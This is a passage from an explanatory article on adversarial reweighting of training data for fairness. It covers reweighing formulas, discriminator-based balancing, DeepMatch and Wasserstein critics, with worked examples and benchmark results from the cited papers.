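# Adversarial reweighting of training data for fairness

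## Fair training weights and the idea of a discriminator

Adversarial reweighting is a machine-learning technique for reducing differences in how a model treats social groups. It leaves every training record unchanged but gives each one a weight, a number that sets how much the record counts during training. A second model, the discriminator, is trained to predict a person's group from their record, and the weights shift until it can do no better than chance. The technique combines weighting formulas for fairness, which date from 2009, with adversarial training, which became popular after 2014.

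### How group differences enter a classifier

A classifier takes the features of a record, such as a job applicant's education and work history, and returns a yes-or-no prediction. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its predictions match the known outcomes of past records as closely as possible on average. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that reflect ability from patterns that reflect how earlier decision-makers treated people. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives the example of an employment bureau whose records systematically favour Caucasian men for senior posts. A model fitted to those records will continue to favour these men.

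In another example, discrimination arises without prejudice. A bank wants to know whether an applicant's family could help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job, but it cannot observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a model that uses ethnicity as a proxy will be more accurate but discriminatory.

Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation*, point out that the majority group has more records and so dominates the average loss that training minimises. A model can therefore fit the minority badly and still score well overall. They call this representation bias.

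Deleting the protected attribute, the characteristic (such as sex or race) on which decisions should not depend, may not make a model fair, because the remaining features can reveal it. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2024) lists this approach as "fairness through unawareness" and notes this weakness. *FAIR* (Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of place of residence, which correlates with race. US law has recognised the problem for decades. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) cites Griggs v. Duke Power, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that selected workers by test scores and high school diplomas. The rule did not mention race, but both qualifications correlated strongly with it.

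How much deletion helps is a question for data, and four public datasets recur in this field:

- Adult, also called Census Income, holds 48,842 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the share who do is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women.
- COMPAS describes criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a risk-scoring tool. The label records whether the person reoffended within two years.
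- German Credit is small, with 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad credit risks.
- CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with forty yes-or-no tags such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat".

Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree with and without the protected attribute on Adult, German Credit and two other datasets. They compared how often the tree gave each group the favourable prediction.

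| Dataset | Gap with the attribute (points) | Gap without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| German Credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deleting the sex attribute roughly halved the gap in the Dutch census and changed it little in the other datasets. The gap rose slightly on Adult, which is not surprising because that dataset also has a "relationship" field whose values, such as husband and wife, indicate a person's sex. Deleting the features most correlated with sex as well typically reduced both the gap and accuracy in the same experiments.

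### Weighted loss and fairness gaps

Weighting keeps all the features and changes the average. Write x for the features of a record, s for its protected attribute, y for its label (1 for the favourable outcome) and f for the classifier. A loss function L measures how badly the prediction f(x) fits the label. Weighted training looks for the f that minimises

Σ wᵢ · L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

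where the sum runs over all records i. Equal weights give ordinary training. A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering the record twice, and a weight of 0 removes it. For algorithms that cannot accept weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest drawing a new training set in which records appear in proportion to their weights.

Whether the result is fair depends on the measure. The demographic parity gap compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction ŷ = 1:

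|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|.

Several papers, including one by Zhao and colleagues, call this difference disparate impact. The term comes from US employment law, where the usual rule of thumb is a ratio. Feldman and colleagues adopt this "80 percent rule", under which a selection process has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's success rate is at most four fifths of the other group's.

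An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in the rate of false positives or false negatives, so measuring it requires the true label. A false positive is a favourable prediction for someone whose label is 0, and a false negative is an unfavourable prediction for someone whose label is 1. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, follow the standard terminology, in which a classifier satisfies equalized odds if both rates match across groups and equal opportunity if only one of them must. Which error matters more depends on the application. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, concentrate on false negatives because a missed diagnosis can be fatal. They see more reason to worry about false alarms in criminal justice, and cite the finding that the COMPAS tool wrongly predicted reoffending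 more often for Black people than for White people.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the employer accepts 36 of the men and 12 of the women. A classifier that reproduced every decision would make no errors, so its error-rate gaps would be zero, but its parity gap would be 60% minus 30%, or 30 points. Kamiran and Calders prove that closing such a gap while keeping the total number of acceptances fixed lowers accuracy by at least twice the product of the two group shares, times the gap. Here that is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.30, or 14.4 points. This may not be a real loss, because accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions. If those decisions were unfair, a model that disagrees with some of them may be better, as both Kamiran and Calders and Feldman and colleagues concede.

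### Weights from a formula

The best-known weights need no training. The method, which its inventors spell "reweighing", first appeared in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), and Kamiran and Calders set it out in full two years later. If the label had nothing to do with the group, the share of records with group s and label y would be the product P(s)P(y). The data contain the share P(s,y) instead. The weight is the ratio of the two:

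w(s,y) = P(s)P(y) / P(s,y).

Multiplying the observed share by this weight gives P(s,y) · w(s,y) = P(s)P(y), so group and label are independent in the weighted data. Summing this product over the labels gives P(s), so each group keeps its total weight, and summing it over the groups gives P(y), so the overall acceptance rate does not change.

For the 100 applicants the overall acceptance rate is 48%, and the weights come out as follows.

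| Cell | Records | Expected under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 36 | 60 × 0.48 = 28.8 | 0.80 |
| Rejected men | 24 | 60 × 0.52 = 31.2 | 1.30 |
| Accepted women | 12 | 40 × 0.48 = 19.2 | 1.60 |
| Rejected women | 28 | 40 × 0.52 = 20.8 | 0.743 |

Accepted men now have a total weight of 28.8 out of 60, and accepted women have 19.2 out of 40, so both weighted acceptance rates are 48%.

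The formula needs only four counts and no tuning, which helps explain why it is still used. It is part of AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, and *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) benchmarks it alongside three other widely studied methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Its effect on a given model is less certain than the 48% suggests, and Ionescu and colleagues show that it can increase the number of missed cases in one of the groups.

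The formula's basic limitation is that its weights depend only on group and label. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, note that k yes-or-no protected attributes and a yes-or-no label allow only 2^(k+1) different weights, however large the dataset. With sex as the protected attribute, the 48,842 people in the Adult dataset share four weights. Because each group keeps its total weight, the formula also does not correct representation bias, so women still make up 40% of the weighted applicants.

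Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 60 men work part time (4 accepted, 6 rejected), as do 24 of the 40 women (3 accepted, 21 rejected). After weighting, part-timers still account for 51% of the women's weight but only 18% of the men's. The weighted acceptance rate is 58% among full-timers and 25% among part-timers, so a classifier trained on this data with working hours as its only feature accepts all full-timers and no part-timers. It therefore accepts 50 of the 60 men and 16 of the 40 women, a parity gap of 43 points, even though the weighted training labels show no gap. Weights that vary from record to record could also even out working hours between the sexes, for instance by giving full-time women more weight than part-time women with the same label.

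Early evidence favoured treating records within a cell differently from one another. Kamiran and Calders also tested "preferential sampling", which aims for the same cell totals by duplicating or dropping the records closest to the decision boundary, where they expected past discrimination to have had the most effect. On Adult, one nearest-neighbour classifier had a gap of 17.93 points on the original data and 0.11 points after preferential sampling. Across the learning algorithms they tried on that dataset, preferential sampling generally combined accuracy and parity better than the plain weights did.

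### Before training or during it

Weights fixed before training are a form of pre-processing, and any later model can use them, including one built by someone else. This matters because, as Madras and colleagues describe, a company may sell its data to buyers who care only about accuracy or who actively want to discriminate, and it can intervene only before the sale.

In-processing changes the training procedure itself, so that the weights can respond to the model as it learns. Petrović and colleagues favour this route. Their complaint about weights computed in advance is that the computation takes no account of the model's architecture or loss function, and so may produce weights that suit the model poorly. The price, presumably, is that weights fitted to one model come with less assurance for the next. (Post-processing, the remaining option, adjusts a finished model's predictions, for example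 by moving the threshold for acceptance, and involves no training weights.)

A method can learn its weights without giving every record its own. Saini and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which proposes sets of weights, trains a model with each set and breeds new sets from those that produced the most accurate and fairest models. Each set contains only one weight per combination of group and label. To choose thousands of separate weights sensibly, a method needs a criterion that takes the features into account.

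### Guessing the group as a test of fairness

A discriminator is a model trained to predict s from the other features. The training weights are good when the discriminator predicts s no better than chance.

The reason that a failed guess says something about fairness is a short argument from Feldman and colleagues. Take any classifier with a parity gap and use it to guess sex: "man" for everyone it accepts, "woman" for everyone it rejects. With acceptance rates of 60% for men and 30% for women, the guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The average of the two, called the balanced error rate, is 35%. In general,

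balanced error rate = (1 − gap) / 2.

A coin toss has a balanced error rate of 50%, so any classifier with a parity gap also predicts the group better than chance. Therefore, if no function of the features can predict the group with a balanced error rate below 50%, no classifier that uses those features can have a parity gap. Averaging the error over groups matters because a guess can be right more than half the time just by naming the larger group. Calling all of the 100 applicants men is right 60% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish the groups, and its balanced error rate is exactly 50%.

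Madras and colleagues build a guarantee on the same reasoning. They score a discriminator by adding the shares of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting one. The best possible discriminator's score is an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier later trained on the same features. A similar bound holds for equalized odds if the discriminator also receives the true label. The guarantee requires the best possible discriminator, but in practice the discriminator is a network with limited size and training, and a stronger one might succeed where it fails. Madras and colleagues warn that a weak discriminator leads the data owner to underestimate the unfairness that others could produce.

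### From changing features to changing weights

Training one model against another became popular with generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce synthetic data such as images. A generator turns random noise into images, while a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between the two, and each improves in response to the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. For a fixed generator, they show, the best discriminator outputs

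D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)),

where the two p's are the probability densities of real and generated images at the point x. If the densities are equal everywhere, D(x) is ½ everywhere and the discriminator has nothing left to exploit. The formula works for any two populations. With men and women in place of real and generated images, and equal total weight for each, an output of ½ everywhere means that the features carry no information about sex.

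*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the idea to fairness. In this method, an encoder network converts each person's features into a new set of numbers, called a representation, and an adversary tries to predict the protected attribute from it. The encoder is trained to make the adversary's predictions fail. It could do this by giving everyone the same representation, which would be useless, so the method adds one network that predicts the label from the representation and another that reconstructs the original features. On Adult and on a set of hospital records, the method improved on an earlier technique for fair representations at most of the trade-offs between accuracy and parity that Edwards and Storkey tried. Madras and colleagues later matched the adversary's objective to each fairness measure and found that classifiers trained on their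 representations could stay fair on prediction tasks that were not used to train the encoder.

Adversarial reweighting keeps the adversary but removes the encoder. *Adversarial Balancing for Causal Inference* (Ozery-Flato, Thodoroff and colleagues, 2018) did this to compare medical and other treatments when the people who received them differ from those who did not. Its "generator" reweights existing records instead of creating new ones. Petrović and colleagues applied adversarial weights to fairness in 2020, as did Zhao and colleagues in 2023, using a different measure of the distance between groups.

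A weighted dataset is easier to inspect than an encoded one because its features are unchanged. Its income column still contains incomes, and anyone can look up which records gained or lost influence, whereas an encoded record is a string of numbers with no plain meaning. Petrović and colleagues even interpret the weight as an indication of how fair an individual record is.

Reweighting also loses an encoder's guarantee for new applicants. An encoder can process each new applicant before the classifier makes its prediction, so the guarantee of Madras and colleagues extends to new applicants as long as they resemble the people in the training data. Weights apply only to the training records. If a discriminator cannot separate the weighted groups, any classifier has a small parity gap on the weighted data. But the classifier is applied to unweighted people, whose features still differ between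 the groups, so the gap among them depends on which rule it has learned.

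## How a discriminator finds weights that make two groups look alike

Doctors do not assign treatments at random. If younger patients are more likely to get a drug, those who took it will probably recover more often than those who did not, even if the drug does nothing. One remedy is to weight the records of treated patients so that their ages, and everything else known about them before treatment, look like those of patients in general. Their weighted recovery rate then estimates what the recovery rate would be if everyone took the drug.

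Ozery-Flato and colleagues designed adversarial balancing for this problem. The method weights the records in one set, the source, so that the weighted set resembles another, the target. In the drug example, the source is the treated patients and the target is all patients. Comparing two treatments requires one run per treatment, with the same target in both runs.

The procedure does not depend on why the two sets differ. With men as the source and women as the target, it searches for weights that give the men the same mix of ages, jobs and working hours as the women. It can also match each group to the whole population, so that neither group is the standard for the other.

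The medical use requires two assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Fairness work can drop this assumption if it aims only to balance the recorded features. The second is that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Fairness work still needs an equivalent assumption for protected groups. If the target group includes part-time engineers and the source group has none, reweighting cannot add them to the source.

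### The ideal weights

For a record with features x, the ideal weight is the ratio of how common such records are in the two sets:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

A kind of record that is twice as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of 2. Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that weighting by this ratio makes the average of any function over the source equal its unweighted average over the target. A discriminator's output is one such function, so its average doesn't distinguish the weighted source from the target.

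Nobody knows the two distributions, and counting records is a poor way to estimate them because, with many features, almost every record is unique. The traditional solution, inverse propensity weighting, trains a model to estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment and weights treated patients by one over that probability. Small errors in the estimate can greatly distort the weights. If a patient's true probability is 4% and the model estimates 2%, the weight is twice what it should be. Kallus (2018) argues in *DeepMatch* that neural networks make this problem worse because their estimated probabilities tend to be overconfident and close to 0 or 1.

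Adversarial balancing also trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, but it sets the weights gradually instead of converting the classifier's probabilities into weights in one step. It adjusts the weights a little, trains a new classifier on the weighted data, and adjusts them again.

### The algorithm

The procedure of Ozery-Flato and colleagues has five steps:

1. Label every target record 0 and every source record 1. Start with equal weights within the source, scaled so that the two sets have the same total weight.
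2. Train a discriminator to predict these labels from the features, using the weights in its loss.
3. Compute the discriminator's loss ℓᵢ on each source record i. The loss is low if the discriminator recognises the record as source and high if it mistakes the record for target.
4. Multiply each source record's weight by exp(αℓᵢ), where α is the step size.
5. Rescale the source weights so that their average is 1 again, and go back to step 2.

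For a source with m records, steps 4 and 5 together are

wᵢ ← m · wᵢ exp(αℓᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(αℓⱼ).

Source records gain weight when the discriminator misclassifies them as target records, because the source has too few records like them. Records that are easy to recognise as source are too common there, so they lose weight in the rescaling.

Formally, the weights and the discriminator d play a game with the value

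max over w, min over d, of [average loss on the target + (1/m) Σ wᵢℓᵢ].

The discriminator minimizes its total loss, and the weights should maximize the smallest loss it can achieve. With the discriminator held fixed, the total loss is linear in the weights, and its slope with respect to wᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ. An ordinary gradient step would add a multiple of ℓᵢ to each weight. Exponentiated gradient ascent instead multiplies each weight by a positive factor, which keeps every weight positive, so the weights then only need rescaling.

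The linearity also explains why the algorithm takes a single step before it trains a new discriminator. If it kept adjusting the weights against the same discriminator, the best response would be to put all the weight on the source record with the highest loss. The next discriminator would easily recognise a source of only one record.

Each exponentiated step increases the loss while keeping the new weights close to the old ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Because the weights start equal, Ozery-Flato and colleagues expect few extreme values. In their experiments, the same classifier gave less variable estimates when they used it as a discriminator than when they used it for inverse propensity weighting.

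### A worked example

Suppose there are only two kinds of record, a and b. The target is half a and half b, while the source is 80% a and 20% b. The ideal weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for b.

This example assumes the best possible discriminator and log loss, which is −ln D(x) for a source record x, where D(x) is the estimated probability that the record comes from the source. If p is a type's share of the target and q is its current share of the weighted source, Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the best discriminator gives D = q/(p + q). This is 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.62, for type a and 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.29, for type b.

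With a step size of 1, the multiplier exp(−ln D) is 1/D, which is 1.625 for a and 3.5 for b. Multiplying and rescaling gives weights of 0.8125 and 1.75, so b now makes up 35% of the weighted source. In general, a type with share q and target share p gets a new share proportional to q × (p + q)/q = p + q, which rescales to (p + q)/2. This is halfway between the old share and the target, so the gap halves in every round.

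| Round | Share of b in the source | Weight of a | Weight of b | Discriminator's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.67 | 2.31 | 51.9% |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.625 | 2.50 | 50.0% |

The accuracies come from guessing "source" for every a and "target" for every b. At the start, these guesses are right for 80% of the source and 50% of the target, an average of 65%.

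In real runs, the discriminator is imperfect. Ozery-Flato and colleagues also used the 0–1 loss in their reported experiments. This loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so all misclassified records get the same multiplier, however close the discriminator came to classifying them correctly. They reduced the step size steadily from 1 in the first round to about 0.1 in the twentieth and last. With these settings, the share of b in the example would go from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.57 and then 0.45, overshooting the target and coming back by smaller and smaller amounts.

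### H-divergence and the error bound

How much has been gained when the discriminator does badly? The usual measure is the H-divergence, where H is the set of classifiers that the discriminator can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. It is the largest difference that any classifier h in H can find between the two sets:

d_H = max over h in H of |P_source(h = 1) − P_target(h = 1)|,

with the source probability computed from the weighted records. (Some definitions multiply this by 2.) It is the same kind of quantity as the parity gap, so the earlier relation between gap and error rate applies, and the discriminator's best balanced accuracy is (1 + d_H)/2. In the example d_H is 0.30 at the start and 0.15 after one round.

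Ozery-Flato and colleagues use it to bound the error of a weighted average, such as the recovery rate of treated patients. Their bound has one term for the H-divergence that remains and another for how uneven the weights are. Kallus derives a similar split for the expected squared error. For a single weighted average over m source records with fixed features, and outcomes that vary around their expected value with variance σ², it is

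expected squared error = (bias)² + σ² · (Σwᵢ²) / m².

The bias is the difference that remains because the weighted source still has the wrong mix of features. If the expected outcome f(x) lies between 0 and 1, and H contains every rule of the form "is f(x) above this threshold?", the bias can't exceed d_H. The last term is random noise, which is smallest when all the weights are equal, because unequal weights can let a few records dominate the average.

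Suppose 60% of type a patients and 40% of type b patients recover, so the target's true recovery rate is 50%. The unweighted source would give an average estimate of 56%, a bias of 6 percentage points. Each round of the algorithm reduces this bias but increases the noise.

| Round | d_H | Average squared weight | Typical error, 100 records (points) | Typical error, 10,000 records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
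| Start | 0.30 | 1.00 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.14 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 1.32 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 1.43 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.56 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Stopping after two rounds is best with 100 source records, because the remaining bias is small compared with the noise. With 10,000 records the noise hardly matters, so more rounds still help. Perfect balance is therefore the wrong goal for a small group, and fairness datasets often contain small groups.

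The algorithm of Ozery-Flato and colleagues controls the trade-off between even weights and exact balance only indirectly, through the step size and the number of rounds. Kallus adds an explicit penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights, so a larger λ makes the weights more even but the balance less exact. In fairness applications, the weighted average is typically the training loss rather than a recovery rate, but uneven weights still make it, and so the trained classifier, more dependent on a few records.

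### How powerful the discriminator should be

Kallus explains why the discriminator must be restricted. When features are continuous, no source record is exactly the same as any target record, so an unrestricted discriminator could memorise which set each record came from and separate the two sets perfectly. Its loss would be zero under good and bad weights alike, so it would give no indication of how to improve them.

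The discriminator therefore has to ignore some differences. *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* (2025) makes the same point in statistical terms. The ideal weights balance every function of the features, which is generally impossible with a finite dataset. Practical methods choose a class of functions, accept approximate balance for that class and penalise uneven weights. The class may be linear functions, networks of a given size, or functions whose output changes only gradually between similar records, as with a Wasserstein critic.

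A discriminator chosen from too small a class of models misses differences that matter. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no linear model can beat a constant guess under the usual convex losses, including log loss, exactly when the two groups have the same average on every feature. For example, if most men in a dataset are about 40 and most women are about 20 or about 60, with an average of 40 in both groups, a logistic regression on age would find no difference and the weights would not change, but a small decision tree would detect the difference.

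Ozery-Flato and colleagues tested several discriminators on simulated data, where the correct answer is known. They used logistic regression, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (which can draw curved boundaries), and neural networks with one to three hidden layers. There were three benchmarks:

- The Kang–Schafer benchmark has four normally distributed features, which the algorithm sees either directly or after a nonlinear distortion.
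- In the circular benchmark, the probability of treatment falls from 95% at the centre of a square to about 24% at its corners.
- The ACIC benchmark comes from a causal inference competition. It contains 77 simulated datasets built on 4,802 real records with 58 features, and each dataset has 100 random versions.

The Kang–Schafer and circular datasets came in five sizes from 200 to 5,000 records, with 100 repetitions of each. Adversarial balancing usually beat inverse propensity weighting when both used the same classifier. Logistic regression was the best discriminator on Kang–Schafer, the support vector machine on the circular data, and neural networks on ACIC. Nobody knows in advance which discriminator will suit a dataset, so the more useful result is probably that a simple selection rule came second on all three benchmarks. The rule picked the classifier that best separated the unweighted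 sets in five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, repeating until each fifth has been tested. On the Kang–Schafer and circular data, the choice of discriminator mattered less as the number of records grew, and with 5,000 records all the discriminators did about equally well.

Memorisation affected even these small networks. To save time, Ozery-Flato and colleagues computed each record's loss in their main experiments with a discriminator that had trained on that record. When they repeated the experiments with losses from held-out records, the results for neural networks improved.

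### DeepMatch: weights from a network

In the algorithm above every source record has its own freely adjustable weight. DeepMatch replaces these with a second neural network g, which takes a record's features and produces the weight

w(x) = exp(g(x)).

Kallus borrowed the exponential from propensity weighting, which makes untreated patients resemble treated ones by weighting the untreated by their odds of treatment. In a logistic model, those odds are an exponential. Using a common output function that cuts off at zero instead would give many records no weight, and functions with a fixed maximum could not produce large weights.

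Kallus proves that finding free weights is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In each round, Kallus's algorithm trains a discriminator fully, finds the source record that most needs more weight and moves some of the total weight to it. Across 2,000 simulations of a small example with two features and up to 500 records, the weights found using a logistic regression discriminator gave the lowest error of the methods compared.

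This version does not scale well. It adds weight to one record at a time, so giving 10,000 records a positive weight takes about 10,000 rounds, each of which requires fully training a discriminator. The exponentiated-gradient update changes all the weights at once, but it still trains a discriminator in every round. Free weights are also hard to use with mini-batches, the small random portions of the data that large networks normally learn from, because the weights must add up to a fixed total over the whole dataset.

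During training, DeepMatch replaces the fixed total weight with a penalty of φ per unit of weight. On each mini-batch, the discriminator takes a small step to improve its classification, and the weighting network takes one to make it worse. Afterwards, the method rescales the weights, holds them fixed and trains the discriminator alone for a few more passes to measure how well it can separate the groups. It repeats this process for many values of φ and several random starting points, then keeps the best weights. The first experiment below used 50 values and 5 starts, or 250 runs in total.

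| | Free weights | Weighting network |
|---|---|---|
| What the method adjusts | One number per source record | The parameters of a network |
| Similar records | Similar weights only if the discriminator treats them alike | Usually similar weights |
| Records outside the training set | No weight | The network can compute one |
| Large datasets | Difficult with mini-batches | Designed for mini-batches |
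| Main risk | Extreme weights on single records | Unstable training, and a network too simple to express good weights |

Kallus compared DeepMatch with other methods on two simulated problems, with 1,000 records and 50 repetitions each. The task was to estimate the average effect of a treatment on those who received it.

The first problem had six features. The probability of treatment was 5% if an odd number of them were positive and 95% otherwise. Any five of the features had the same distribution in both groups, so predicting who was likely to be treated required all six. The second problem used images of handwritten digits. The lightest 10% of images counted as treated among the digits 0 to 4, and the lightest 90% among the digits 5 to 9. The outcome depended mainly on which digit the image showed. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each method.

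| Method | Six features | Digit images |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10.53 | 3.90 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 10.38 | 6.43 |
| Inverse propensity weights, rescaled | 10.50 | 3.35 |
| Regression with a neural network | 10.24 | 2.62 |
| DeepMatch, λ = 0 | 4.28 | 2.44 |
| DeepMatch, λ > 0 | 3.98 | 2.57 |

On the six features, DeepMatch cut the error by more than half and removed nearly all of the bias (from −8.33 to −0.45). The propensity weights were barely better than no weights, which suggests that their network never learned the odd-or-even rule. Larger networks might have narrowed the difference, but DeepMatch did better with networks of the same size, which had only four hidden layers of two neurons each. Its task may have been easier, because the discriminator only has to find differences that affect the outcome, not reconstruct the treatment rule.

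DeepMatch did less well on images, where it was only slightly better than regression. Its average error was still 2.24, compared with 3.90 without weights. Part of the reason may be that an image's digit and brightness completely determined whether it was treated. Images with the same digit and brightness were therefore always in the same group, which made exact balance impossible. Kallus's proof that the method finds the right answer in large samples assumes that the groups overlap, that the discriminator can represent the true outcome function, and that training finds the best possible weights. The version published two years later, Kallus (2020), adds experiments on clinical data.

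### What "cannot recover the attribute" means

Madras and colleagues warned that even when one discriminator does no better than chance, another might. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) demonstrated this with encoders in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained an encoder for tweets against an adversary that tried to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect). The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 56.0% and 63.1%.

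Making the adversary larger did not reliably solve the problem. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. This helped for some attributes, but for race in the sentiment task, no larger network beat the original. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a plain logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training, and gives limited adversary capacity as one possible reason.

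An encoder can learn to exploit the current weaknesses of one adversary. Weights may be less prone to this problem. The algorithm of Ozery-Flato and colleagues, for example, trains a discriminator to completion in every round. DeepMatch is more exposed because its two networks change together, though training the discriminator further at the end is a partial safeguard. It is still sensible to test finished weights with new discriminators of several types.

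The test should also use new records where possible. He and colleagues point out that one common method of erasing an attribute from embeddings, or learned representations, guarantees that a linear classifier will perform at chance on the data used for the erasure. Its failure there is therefore not evidence that it would fail on other data. Learned weights have a milder form of the same problem, since they were fitted to defeat discriminators on the same records. A weighting network has a practical advantage here because it can assign weights to held-out records.

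The log loss that counts as chance level depends on the groups' total weights. If the two groups have equal weight, a discriminator that can't tell them apart has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. If the weights are unequal, the chance-level loss is lower. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, uses the entropy of the group shares as chance level, which was 0.536 for one attribute. Someone who expected 0.693 there would see a loss near 0.536 and wrongly conclude that the discriminator had learned a lot.

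Even when reweighting succeeds, it matches the groups only on the variables given to the discriminator, which may be the raw features or just an embedding of them. Groups that match on an embedding can still differ in details that the embedding leaves out, and a later model trained on the raw features can use those details. Some methods give the discriminator only outcomes, which may leave the groups' features as different as before.

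Most importantly for fairness, matching the features does not equalise the labels. Return to the example with types a and b, and suppose the label is whether an employer accepted the applicant:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted among a | 70% | 50% |
| Accepted among b | 40% | 20% |
| Accepted overall, unweighted | 64% | 35% |
| Accepted overall, with ideal feature weights | 55% | 35% |

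The weights give both groups the same mix of a and b, but they close only 9 points of the 29-point gap between their acceptance rates. The other 20 points are a difference between people with the same recorded features. If the source were patients who took a drug and the target patients who did not, these 20 points would be the estimated effect of the drug. Between men and women, the difference may be discrimination, and a classifier that can infer sex may learn to reproduce it. Weights that match the groups on features reliably match them on labels only if people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label in both groups, a condition Kimura and Hino call covariate shift.

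The remedy is to give the discriminator the label as well as the features, because the two together can reveal differences that neither shows separately. In an extreme case adapted from He and colleagues, there are equal numbers of accepted men, rejected men, accepted women and rejected women. Accepted men and rejected women are all of type a, and the others are all of type b. Both sexes are half a and half b and have the same acceptance rate, so neither type nor decision alone helps predict a person's sex, but the two together identify it every time.

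He and colleagues also state the conflict between parity and error-rate measures more generally. If the label is associated with the group, a score that carries any information about the label can't have the same distribution in both groups overall and also among people with the same label. Someone who edits an embedding has to choose between these two conditions, because the labels don't change. Weights can avoid the conflict, at least in the training data, by removing the association between label and group. If the discriminator sees both the features and the label and can't tell the groups apart, both conditions hold in the weighted data, as far as that discriminator can detect.

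The drawback of matching type and label together is that the weights become less even. In the hiring example, they range from 0.45 for accepted applicants of type a to 3.33 for rejected applicants of type b. Their average square is 1.83, compared with 1.56 for the weights that match type alone.

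## Matching group distributions by Wasserstein distance under a limit on the weights

Zhao and colleagues use a critic, a network whose score for each record can be any number, whereas the discriminators described so far estimate a probability or make a yes-or-no guess. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups' distributions, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The method then shifts weight towards the majority records closest to the minority, within a limit on how uneven the weights can be.

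The idea comes from domain adaptation, where a model trained on one collection of data has to work on another. *Adversarial Reweighting with α-Power Maximization for Domain Adaptation* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2021 method, which gives low weight to training images from categories that the new collection lacks. Zhao and colleagues replace the training images with the majority group and the new collection with the minority group. Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2024) published a later version at the IEEE Big Data conference as *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance to Achieve Demographic Parity*. The new title replaces "bias mitigation" with "demographic parity", the only fairness measure that improved in every experiment.

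### Estimating the distance with a critic

Suppose five men work 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 hours a week, and five women work 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. Moving every man down by 5 hours turns the men's distribution into the women's with the smallest possible average change, so the Wasserstein distance is 5.

An ordinary discriminator gives less information than a Wasserstein critic when the groups do not overlap. If every man worked 50 hours, a discriminator could separate the groups perfectly whether every woman worked 40 hours or 49, but the Wasserstein distance would be 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. A critic can therefore rank the majority records by how close they are to the minority, even if none matches a minority record exactly.

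Comparing every possible way of moving the mass is expensive with many records. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same distance in another form:

W = max over g of [average of g over the majority − average of g over the minority].

The maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning functions whose value changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between two records. In the example the best choice is g(hours) = hours, which gives 40 − 35 = 5. The critic is a neural network trained to approximate the best g. (Zhao and colleagues define the distance with squared lengths, but this formula belongs to the unsquared version, so that is what their critic estimates.)

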